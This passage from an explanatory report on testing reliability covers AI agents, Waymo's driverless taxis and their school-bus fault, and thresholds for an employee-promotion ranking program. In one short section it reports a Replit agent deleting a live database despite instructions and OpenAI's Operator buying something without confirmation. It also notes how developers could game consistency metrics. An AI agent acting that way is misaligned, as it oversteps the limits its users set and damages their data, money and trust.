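GPT-5-mini got all 90 runs right. If those were 90 independent demands, the tester could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3.3%. But there were only nine chemicals, and nine independent successes only show that the rate is below about 28%. The other two models' failures suggest that the second figure is closer to the truth. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's 30 failures were all ten runs on each of three chemicals, and all seven of Gemini-2.5-Flash's failures involved a single chemical. More runs on the same nine chemicals would have revealed little about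 other chemicals.

Rabanser and colleagues' τ-bench results have a similar limit, because five runs of 26 tasks give 130 results but cover only 26 situations. A tester needs many runs of each task to estimate consistency, and many different tasks, sampled in the proportions customers bring them, to estimate the probability of failure in use.

Dependence between failures also limits how much a provider gains from using several agents. If three agents each fail on 10% of demands, a majority vote fails on only 2.8% when their failures are independent, but on 10% when they always fail together. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their failure rates greatly underestimates how often they all fail at once.

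Combining different models may help, but Tunctürk and colleagues found no clear gain over choosing the best one. Majority voting among their three models produced one wrong result in 90 runs, while GPT-5-mini alone produced none. The software that combines the answers can also fail, and Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that if it failed on 5% of demands, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the second-best model.

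### When the model changes

All this evidence applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. After an update to the model, even a record of 3,000 demands without a failure does not describe the current system. Pan and colleagues say the same of changes to the prompt, the tools or the documents that the agent consults.

The model behind an agent can change without any action by the agent's provider. During the work on *Humanity's First Exam*, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An airline whose agent used the older model would have ended up with a different agent without changing its own software. Tunctürk and colleagues requested their two commercial models by general names rather than dated versions, so anyone who repeats their test later may be testing different models.

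Pan and colleagues recommend recording each change and retesting the parts it affects. This works for a new refund tool, which mainly affects refunds. But a new language model can affect everything, so the provider has to retest everything or argue that the old evidence is still relevant. Baheri and Wei's upper bounds for tool-using agents avoid part of this problem.

The provider can run a fixed set of tasks before and after every update to see which results have changed. It also needs fresh tasks, since developers may gradually adjust the agent to do well on the fixed ones.

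### Better scores and better reliability

A provider can raise a reliability score without making the agent more dependable. An agent that stored its first answer to each request and repeated it would have perfect outcome consistency, even on requests it got wrong. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could game their metrics this way and create a false sense of security.

Even a real improvement on one measure of reliability may not improve the others. A Stanford team funded by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, evaluated more than 500 image-recognition models on five measures of reliability, including accuracy on slightly unfamiliar images and the quality of the models' confidence estimates. The team varied the training data, the design of the models and the training method. Almost every change improved one measure and left the others much as they were. CSET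 concludes that performance in the real world, which the tests don't measure, might not improve either.

An important exception was models trained on a large general dataset before learning the specific task, which did better on several measures at once. The language models behind today's agents all start this way, so the overall result may be less discouraging for them. But the study covered image classifiers, and the split between calibration and discrimination on GAIA suggests that agents can also improve in one respect but not another.

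Rabanser and colleagues examined three incidents to connect their metrics with real failures. A coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The researchers argue that their tests could have revealed each weakness before release.

That is plausible, but they chose the relevant metric after they knew what had gone wrong, and they didn't run the tests on those agents. A stronger check would score a group of agents first, then see whether the ones with better scores fail less often in use. Until someone does this, a provider has more reason to trust a failure rate measured on its own customers' requests than a high average of general-purpose metrics.

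## Reliability in use: driverless taxis

Tests before release cover only the situations that someone chose to test, while a system in service faces whatever situations its users and surroundings produce, as often as they really occur. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has one of the largest records of performance in service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but they drove past stopped school buses while children were getting on and off.

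### A purpose that an inspector can check

In California, a company must state its cars' *operational design domain* before it can run a driverless service. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers:

- all types of road, including freeways, city streets and car parks
- all speed limits
- all rain and fog, but not widespread snow or ice on the road
- all times of day and night
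- the parts of Northern and Southern California marked on a map.

An inspector can compare this statement of intended purpose with the record of any trip. A crash on a rainy street at midnight is a failure inside the domain, whereas a car on a snow-covered road shouldn't have been driving at all. The word "widespread" leaves some room for argument, since Waymo gives no depth or area of snow. The list also sets no acceptable crash rate, since it covers only where and when the cars may drive.

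Waymo can restrict its operations at any time, but it needs approval from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before it expands its operating area, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

Experience on the road can also lead a company to shrink the domain. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It also restricted freeway driving after finding that the cars could enter closed construction zones, according to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Such restrictions reduce the risk quickly but don't make the software better at handling floods or roadworks. Anyone comparing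 crash rates over time therefore needs to know whether the domain changed.

### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which counts every crash in which its car made contact, regardless of who was at fault. The table covers all 271.3 million miles. The crash counts and intervals follow from Waymo's published rates and differences.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
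|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo staff set out the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They build the human baseline in three steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
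2. For the "any injury" outcome, they add an allowance for crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that this is 32% of injury crashes.
3. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is two crashed vehicles in 200 miles, or one per 100 miles. Treating it as one crash in 200 miles would halve the human rate and make the taxis look twice as bad by comparison.

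The intervals allow for chance but not for mistakes in the baseline. Without its allowance for unreported crashes, the baseline would be about 696 injury crashes for human drivers instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

### Criticism and replies

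The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 68% reduction in crashes that a person would normally report to the police, based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. The analysis isn't completely independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and quotes an IIHS executive on its website under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

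The two analyses differ widely in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. They cover different outcomes and years, and Waymo's weighting towards dense districts may explain some of the gap. The gap is wider in Austin, where IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, based on a small sample, while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes over many more miles.

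IIHS is more critical of the federal reporting system. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily provides its driverless mileage. The researchers also had to remove hundreds of duplicate records, then decide case by case which crashes a person would have reported. IIHS concludes that the system can't support continuous monitoring as fleets grow. Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage so that others can repeat its calculations, but this doesn't help anyone assess its competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types across all companies. Its results agree in direction with Waymo's, though the mix doesn't show how often crashes happen.

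Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also points to a study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in this study Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than those in the newest cars. This answers the objection about old cars, but not the one about drunk drivers. A city deciding whether to allow the taxis can reasonably compare them with the average driver, while a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful taxi driver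 would want a stricter comparison.

Empty taxis raise a further problem, since a car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Waymo convincingly replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as the reduction in injury crashes.

### How many miles are enough

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they take far more driving to assess. The US death rate for human drivers is often given as 1.26 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower.

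But 1.26 was the fatality rate for 2023 (Safe Home Alabama, *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories*). The rate fell to 1.10 in 2025 (NHTSA, *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic*, 2026) and to 1.02 in the first half of 2026 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half of 2026*). The required distance grows as human driving gets safer.

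| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury (Waymo's baseline) | 377 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo's baseline) | 21 | 14 million |
| Death, 2023 | 1.26 | 238 million |
| Death, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| Death, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is enough at the 2023 rate but just short of the 294 million needed at the 2025 rate. The fleet drove at least 3.5 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, so it probably passed 294 million during the summer.

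The question remains open because the calculation assumes no deaths, and whether that is true depends on which deaths count. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The Waymo apparently didn't cause his death, but Waymo's crash comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, for both its own cars and human drivers. If his death counts, the required distance at the latest rate rises from 294 million to about 465 million miles.

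The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, where Waymo does little of its driving, so it isn't the right baseline for city streets. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

A fleet can also be safer than human drivers and still fail this test. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would have only about a 22% chance of driving 294 million miles without a death. Evidence about more common outcomes builds up much faster. Waymo's fleet covers 14 million miles in about a month, so the comparison for serious injuries is already fairly precise.

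### The school bus fault

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading. Waymo's cars did this less reliably after a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a bad interaction between an existing feature, meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the release's change to how they predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and make it drive on.

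This kind of failure is easy to miss in testing because the car's first decision, to stop, is right. The car would have passed a test that ended there, so the tester needs a reachability criterion that covers the whole encounter. The system passes only if it can't reach the failure state, in which the car drives past the bus while the stop arm is out.

Waymo's monitoring recorded a car driving past a school bus's stop arm on 22 September, but engineers recognised this as the first known case of the problem only later. That month, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo going round a stopped bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, reasoning in its opening notice that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done this before.

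The Austin school district then reviewed its bus-camera footage and documented 19 violations. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo's recall report, which covers the whole fleet, lists only 12 police citations for the fault, so a provider that counted only citations would have underestimated the problem.

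Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The updated software no longer prioritized staying out of the way over waiting for the bus. No collisions had occurred. Waymo declined the district's request to pause its service while the buses were running, and the district saw several more violations after the update, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*.

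### Whether it recurred

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. This account comes from the federal accident investigators' report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026). The result was the same as before, but the cause was different. The system in service includes the remote assistants, so testing the software alone could not have shown whether the whole system would wait.

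In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to decide whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that this is a reason to investigate, not a finding that the fix failed. The total number of incidents is also hidden in the public filing.

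Without that number, "most" is hard to interpret, because the fleet drove far more after the fix than in the two months before it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in 18 million miles before the fix and 30 in 100 million miles afterwards (invented figures, apart from the rough mileage before the fix). Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the rate had fallen by about 73%. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and the Austin footage shows that many violations never lead to a citation. The violations clearly recurred, which is what matters for children's safety, but it isn't yet clear how often, or whether the original cause was still at work.

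### Why the average didn't reveal it

None of this affected Waymo's crash statistics, because no car hit anyone. Even a direct count of violations would have looked small, because the 12 citations came over seven weeks in which the fleet drove about 14 million miles, or less than one per million miles.

These failures should be counted per encounter rather than per mile, because a car can drive past a stopped school bus only when it meets one. If the fleet met 1,000 stopped buses in that time and drove past 20 of them (invented figures), it failed in 2% of encounters. A provider could set a threshold for this part of the domain alone, such as fewer than one failure in 1,000 encounters. Showing that the system meets this threshold would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure, most of which the provider could stage or simulate before release.

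Human drivers also pass school buses, as five other vehicles did in the January incident, so Waymo's cars may still do better than average. But human drivers make this mistake separately, whereas a software fault puts it into thousands of cars at once. The mistake will recur wherever the same conditions arise until someone changes the software.

### Evidence from older software

Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025. That record couldn't reveal the fault, because the release that introduced it came a month later.

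Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. It argues that separating them would leave too little data on each version, and that recent miles make up most of the total. To decide whether a new release is safe, it relies on tests and a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) rather than the crash record. This is reasonable, because the combined record is good evidence that Waymo's development process has produced safe software on average, but weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

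To provide enough evidence about deaths from its own driving, a single software version would have to cover 294 million miles without one. At 3.5 million miles a week, that would take about 84 weeks. Waymo replaced the August 2025 release after 11 weeks. No version is likely to stay in service long enough to provide that evidence, so any claim about deaths has to rely on data from older software.

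As with AI agents, how much evidence a provider can reuse from the old version depends on what changed. A new way of predicting other road users can affect every junction, and the school bus fault shows that it can also make an old, harmless feature dangerous. After such a change, the provider should repeat its tests across the whole domain and install the new version on a small part of the fleet first. In a month, a tenth of the fleet would drive about 1.5 million miles, enough to detect a large rise in injuries but not a change in deaths. To check how the new version handles school buses, the provider would have to count the taxis' encounters with them.

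## Setting thresholds from purpose and risk: ranking employees for promotion

The insulin pump's manufacturer supplied the dose limit, but most providers have no such outside figure and must work out their own thresholds from what the system is for and what harm it could do. AESIA illustrates part of this process with a fictional program that ranks employees to help a company decide whom to promote.

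### AESIA's six steps

AESIA's method for assessing robustness has six steps, which the fictional provider follows in order.

| Step | What a provider does | What the fictional provider does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set objectives | Decides how robust the system must be and chooses criteria and metrics | Chooses reliability, stability, sensitivity and relevance, with a threshold for each |
| 2. Plan | Chooses statistical, formal or empirical experiments, or a mixture | Combines statistical and empirical methods because it finds no suitable formal one |
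| 3. Run | Carries out the plan and records the data, outputs and results | Stores each experiment with the version of the model that it tested |
| 4. Analyse | Compares the results with the metrics from step 1 | Uses AUC and lift |
| 5. Interpret | Looks at all the results together and over time | Compares them with the values specified in step 1 |
| 6. Decide | Accepts the system or goes back to the step that needs fixing | Repeats the process until the system is robust enough |

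The provider also prepares separate validation data for each criterion and keeps all of it out of training. AESIA doesn't explain why the provider leaves out reachability, but it's probably because the program produces one ranking per promotion round and doesn't act step by step.

The decision to rule out formal methods is less convincing. AESIA writes elsewhere in the guide that at least one formal method can analyse most types of data that neural networks process. A tester can also check some properties of a ranking completely, because they involve few cases. For example, if an employee's record combines data from 12 sources, there are only 78 ways for one or two sources to be missing.

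AUC and lift also measure some of the harms poorly. *Lift* compares the top of a ranking with a random selection. If 10% of all employees deserve promotion and 40% of those on the shortlist do, the lift is 4. Suppose a missing record pushes one deserving employee off the shortlist and another deserving employee takes their place. The lift is still 4, even though the first employee has lost a chance of promotion through a clerical error. AUC can hide such swaps too, because it scores the ranking as a whole. Both metrics also require a list of who deserved promotion, and a company's past promotions may be a biased guide to that. A flip rate counts these swaps and doesn't require such a list.

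The biggest gap is in step 1. The fictional design team sets the thresholds, but AESIA doesn't say how.

### From purpose to tolerated harm

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life cycle. They must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when the system is used for its intended purpose, and estimate and evaluate the risks from foreseeable misuse. They must also test the system against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit its intended purpose, but the article doesn't specify values for them.

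AESIA's guide to Article 9 (2025) calculates risk as impact multiplied by probability. One of its examples is an outsider tampering with the promotion program's training data, causing discriminatory promotions. The risk score helps a team decide which hazards to deal with first, but it can't serve as a pass mark. If the team scores each factor from 1 to 5, a rare disaster (5 × 1) and a frequent nuisance (1 × 5) both score 5, and the team can't work out from that score how many errors are too many.

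A pass mark needs a limit in countable units, such as people harmed per promotion round. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. It treats the risk that remains after precautions (the *residual risk*) separately from the *overall residual risk*. The distinction matters because small allowances add up. A provider that tolerates two wrongly rejected employees per round from each of five hazards has accepted ten in total.

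In AESIA's example, the risk analysis finds that the program may have less information about some employees than about others, because it draws on several sources and many kinds of error can keep an employee's data from arriving. Since the program's purpose is to help decide who gets promoted, the harm to count is a qualified employee dropping off the shortlist because of a missing record.

The acceptable number of such errors is a judgement that depends on how much a lost promotion matters, how soon the next round comes and whether the employee can appeal. Employees should have a say in it because they bear the harm. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management, describes consulting workers and their representatives as essential when a provider develops a system to manage or recruit workers. It lists acceptable risk as a possible subject of these consultations.

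### From tolerated harm to a pass mark

The following chain is illustrative, and all of its starting figures are invented.

1. In each promotion round, 200 employees have incomplete records.
2. The provider decides that missing records may wrongly push at most two of them off the shortlist.
3. Staff review these employees before the company makes its decisions, and the provider assumes that they catch 80% of the wrong changes.
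4. If 20% of the wrong changes get through, at most ten may occur before review.
5. Ten out of 200 is 5%, so the flip rate before review must be no higher than 5%.

To test this, the provider ranks 300 employees with complete records. It then deletes part of one employee's record, copying the gaps that occur in real data, and runs the ranking again. An employee who drops off the shortlist counts as a flip. The provider restores each record before changing the next, because employees compete for the same places and several changes at once would affect each other.

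The program passes if at most eight of the 300 cases flip. Eight is the most flips that still allows the provider to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, using the same kind of upper bound as for the police reports.

The result depends heavily on the human review.

| Share of errors that review catches | Errors allowed before review | Highest flip rate | Most flips in 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
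| 80% | 10 | 5% | 8 |
| 50% | 4 | 2% | 1 |
| None | 2 | 1% | 0 |

If review catches only half of the errors, a program with six flips fails, although it would have passed easily under the original assumption of 80%. The provider therefore needs separate evidence for that assumption. It could plant 50 known errors among real cases and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 40, the observed catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68%. At 68%, the highest acceptable flip rate is about 3%.

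The chain also treats two errors per round as an average, so a program exactly at the 5% limit would by chance have more than two errors after review in nearly one round out of three. If the provider means that 95% of rounds should have no more than two errors, the flip rate before review can be at most about 2%.

The 5% threshold can also look stricter than it is. If one employee in ten makes the shortlist, only about 20 of the 200 with incomplete records are on it, so ten flips would remove half of them before review. A tester could make the program pass by filling the sample with low-ranked employees, who can't drop off the shortlist because they aren't on it. The 300 cases should have the same mix of high- and low-ranked employees as the 200 real ones, and the provider should also report the flip rate among shortlisted employees alone.

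Finally, a program whose true flip rate is below the 5% limit can still fail because the test is small. It would pass only about 45% of the time if its true rate were 3%, and about 85% of the time if it were 2%. A provider can reduce this risk by aiming well below the limit or testing more cases.

### Checking each group of employees

Suppose 60 of the 300 test cases are part-time employees, and six of the eight flips occur among them. The program passes overall, but the flip rate is 10% for part-timers and less than 1% for everyone else. This could happen if part-timers have fewer performance reviews, so losing one changes their score more.

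The provider should therefore apply the 5% limit to each relevant group. A group with fewer than 59 cases can't meet the limit at 95% confidence even if nobody in it flips. The provider can make extra test cases for a small group by deleting data from complete records, which is easier than finding more employees with real gaps. If the company doesn't have 59 employees in the group, the provider can use data from other customers or send everyone in the group to human review.

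Equal flip rates can harm one group more than another. If 60% of part-timers and 10% of full-timers have incomplete records, a 5% flip rate among incomplete records affects 3% of all part-timers and 0.5% of all full-timers. The flip rate measures how the program responds to gaps, so the provider also needs to know how common gaps are in each group. In this case, fixing the source of the missing records would help part-timers more than adjusting the program.

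### When the program fails

AESIA's fictional provider deals with missing records in two ways. Its program lists employees whose records contain less information than average, so that staff can find and correct the gaps. It can also estimate the missing information from employees with complete records and use the estimates to produce an alternative ranking.

The first remedy supports the human review in step 3 of the chain, but comparing employees with the average is a weak check. If a fault deletes the same performance review for everybody, nobody falls below the average. An employee with a long record may also be missing the one document that matters. Listing the documents each employee should have and checking for those would be safer.

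The second remedy works only if employees with gaps resemble those without. Someone returning from a year of parental leave may have no recent reviews, and estimates based on colleagues who worked all year could be badly wrong. The provider should repeat the deletion test on the alternative ranking, because the remedy could reduce flips for most employees but increase them for a few.

If neither remedy is enough, the provider can make the review more thorough, which raises the acceptable flip rate if new evidence shows that reviewers catch more errors. It can also narrow the intended purpose, for example by refusing to rank employees until their records are complete. It shouldn't raise the threshold merely because the program failed. AESIA allows a provider that can't restore the promised robustness to change the documentation and notify its customers, but doing so doesn't make the extra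 lost promotions acceptable.

AESIA's sixth step also makes it easier for a program to pass by chance. A program with a true flip rate of exactly 5% has about a 3% chance of passing a single test. If the provider makes ten changes that have no effect and tests the program on 300 new cases each time, the chance that at least one version passes is about 29%. The provider should therefore use one set of cases during development and keep another for a single final test. AESIA's fictional provider stores every experiment with its model version, so an auditor could at least see how many attempts came before the pass.

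### Documenting the decision

CEN-CENELEC has since published the quality-management standard as EN 18286, which its *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first standard published in support of the AI Act. The standard applies to all sectors and is mainly for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service, according to the Estonian standards body, EVS (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists it as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026. A provider that follows it should therefore benefit from a presumption of conformity with the Act's quality-management rules, but not with the robustness rules in Article 15.

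In the 2025 draft of this standard, CEN-CENELEC requires test plans to include numerical limits, ranges or other verifiable measures for accepting the results. The plans must also set out the test conditions so that someone else can reproduce them. A bare entry such as "flip rate: 5%" would meet the first requirement, but nobody could tell from it when the limit stops being valid. For the promotion program, a more useful record would include:

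- the hazard, the tolerated number of errors and the person who accepted it
- the evidence that reviewers catch 80% of errors
- the rule for deleting records and the method for choosing the 300 employees
- the results for each group, and the version of the program that produced them.

### Monitoring and retesting

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical tests, sets out duties for each stage of a system's life. It covers neural networks, but the same duties make sense for any program that ranks employees.

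| Stage | Duty in the draft | The promotion program |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Specify objectives, metrics and perturbations, and justify the thresholds | Set the 5% limit for missing records |
| Design and development | Describe the data, including gaps and noise, and set thresholds for newly discovered risks | Find out which sources fail, how often and for whom |
| Verification and validation | Test each perturbation separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations | Delete a performance review, then a training record, then both |
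| Deployment | Check whether changes in hardware or software break the thresholds | Repeat part of the test on the customer's computers |
| Operation | Regularly collect representative data and apply the same thresholds | Test before each promotion round |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the original tests and document how the system and its domain have changed | Repeat all the tests after the company merges with another |

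ISO/IEC allows a provider that sets no threshold at inception to set one during design, based on the system's baseline performance. This is practical when nobody knows what is achievable, but it can produce a limit that accommodates the system's existing faults. If the first version of the promotion program has a flip rate of 6%, a team might settle on 7%, which would allow nearly three lost promotions per round after review. A baseline can show whether the 5% limit is realistic, but the team should base the limit on the tolerated harm.

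In another of AESIA's examples, customers install the promotion program on their own computers, where slow processing could delay an employee's score and harm that person's place in the ranking. The fictional provider therefore measures the time per evaluation and the number of evaluations per second, and specifies the minimum hardware. The threshold for speed depends on the deployment and its purpose. If a company has to rank 5,000 employees in eight hours overnight, each evaluation may take at most 5.76 seconds, assuming the program handles one at a time.

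Once the program is in use, the provider can measure real flips by filling in missing records and running the ranking again. The alarm should go off before the flip rate reaches the pass mark. If the program's normal rate is 2%, a round with 200 incomplete records will produce about four flips. Nine or more would occur by chance in about 2% of rounds, so nine is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If the true rate rose to 5%, this alarm would go off in about two rounds out of three.

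The other assumptions need alarms too. If the number of employees with incomplete records doubles to 400, the same 5% flip rate would cause four lost promotions after review instead of two. Keeping the losses at two would mean lowering the limit on the flip rate to 2.5%, even though the program hasn't changed. Reviewers may also catch fewer errors when they have twice as many employees to check.

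ISO/IEC requires the risk assessment to determine how often a system is tested, with more frequent tests for high-risk uses. For a promotion program, timing may matter more than frequency. If a company promotes people once a year, most monthly tests would run when nobody is using the ranking, and a test just after the round would come too late for that year's candidates. The provider should test after the records for the new round are in but before anyone sees the shortlist.

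An alarm also needs a defined response. CEN-CENELEC's quality-management draft requires providers to define what counts as a breach, which may be a single event, several events over a period or a gradual change in performance. After a breach, the provider must look for the cause and check whether similar faults could occur elsewhere. A provider with 50 customers would therefore have to check whether a fault at one affects the others. Some breaches may count as serious incidents, which include infringements of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. The draft generally requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days.

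The provider must also retest the program after an update. The draft allows providers to plan some changes in advance, including changes a system makes as it keeps learning. The documentation can then specify the expected changes in performance, the tests, the numerical limits and the combined effect of all the planned changes. The combined effect is important for the promotion program because five updates that each add one percentage point to the flip rate could raise it from 2% to 7%, even if each update seems harmless. The provider should compare every update with the original 5% limit as well as with the previous version. If the program learns continuously, ISO/IEC requires tests on both the old and the new mix of data, which can reveal whether the program has become worse at cases it used to handle well.

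### When criteria conflict

A ranking should be stable when a record is missing and responsive when an employee's performance changes. Suppose the program averages four quarterly scores, and an employee has three scores of 80 and one missing. If the program counts the missing score as zero, the average falls to 60 and the employee may drop off the shortlist. If it uses the average of the other three scores instead, the result stays at 80.

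The second method is more stable, but it can raise an employee's score when a record is missing. If the lost score was 40, the true average is 70, and the employee gains ten points from the loss. A manager who wanted to help a favourite could deliberately lose the bad review. The provider could instead put the employee on the review list without a final score, which avoids both errors but takes more staff time.

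CEN-CENELEC's draft requires that a system's requirements not conflict. The goals behind them often do, so the provider has to resolve those conflicts before writing the requirements. In this example, the provider could limit the flip rate for missing records to 5% and also require the program to lower the score whenever a genuine bad review arrives. A program can meet both requirements if it distinguishes a missing score from a low one.

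AESIA asks providers to document conflicts between the Act's requirements and explain their preferences. The same practice makes sense for conflicts between robustness criteria. The record should include the rejected options and the extra work the chosen one requires, such as 40 more hours of review per round. Otherwise, a later developer who sees only the extra work might remove the review without realising that the 5% limit depends on it.

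### Who should set the number?

The Act, the draft risk standard and AESIA's guide let the provider of the promotion program set its threshold. The provider knows the program and its users best, but it pays for every extra test and loses money if the program fails. Two providers could set thresholds of 2% and 10% for similar programs and each give a plausible explanation.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that general standards leave providers too much room for arbitrary choices. It proposes adding domain-specific standards that would list likely perturbations and guide the choice of tests and thresholds. It also proposes a shared repository that would collect good practice and let providers suggest new methods between official updates. The paper notes that the European Commission's request for AI standards allows for domain-specific specifications where relevant.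 However, a report by the Commission's research centre favours a few general standards, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary.

Their best evidence is a comparison of two convolutional networks that detect disease in images, one for kidney cancer and one for signs of tuberculosis. The developers of the first tested it against deliberate attacks, and those of the second tested it on X-rays from another country. The difference in testing supports the case against a single general test but weakens the case for sector standards, because even a standard for medical imaging would have to cover both. The promotion program has the same problem. Two companies could use identical software and tolerate the same harm, yet need limits of 5% and 2% because their reviewers catch different shares of the errors.

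A regulator could set one maximum flip rate for everyone, which would make results comparable and keep providers from choosing lenient limits. But that limit would be too strict for a company with careful reviewers and too lax for one without any. It would also be hard to keep up to date.

The best solution is probably to divide the decision. A sector standard or a regulator could set the confidence level, the rules for testing each group and the tolerated harm, for example one lost promotion per 100 employees with incomplete records. Each provider would then calculate its own flip rate from evidence about its customers' records and reviewers. That way, a body that doesn't profit from the answer would make the value judgement, and people who know the system would do the engineering. Employers and unions would still disagree about the tolerated harm, but they could at least argue about lost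 promotions rather than a technical metric.

Someone would still have to check the provider's calculation. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) covers what such a check should include. The researchers screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements for robustness audits. They asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate each requirement. About 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", and 41 of the 43 requirements met the study's standard for strong support, which included agreement from at least 75% of respondents. After reading respondents' comments, the researchers added a 44th requirement, on models, data and services from outside suppliers.

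Under the requirements that apply to the promotion program, audits should adapt thresholds and tests to the domain, compare robustness across groups, and measure whether improving robustness makes something else worse. They should also reassess the system at planned intervals and after important changes, and use standardised metrics and common rules for judging similar claims. This standardisation could conflict with adapting thresholds to each domain, but both are possible if the common rule sets the tolerated harm and the flip-rate threshold varies by domain.

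The survey is weaker evidence than the high level of agreement suggests. Only about 8% of the 1,720 people invited replied, and the researchers recruited many of them through software projects on AI robustness, so the respondents probably already cared about the subject. They rated each requirement separately and didn't have to choose between them on a limited budget, so they could agree that an audit should cover all relevant groups without considering the cost of the extra test cases. Owotogbe and colleagues also note that nobody has yet evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits.

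Their distinction between levels of access is still useful. An auditor who can only submit data to the promotion program and see the ranking can repeat the deletion test and check the flip rate. She needs the company's review records to check that reviewers catch 80% of errors, and she needs the provider's risk file to find out why it tolerates two lost promotions per round. An audit of the software alone could therefore show that the program meets the 5% limit but not whether that limit is right.
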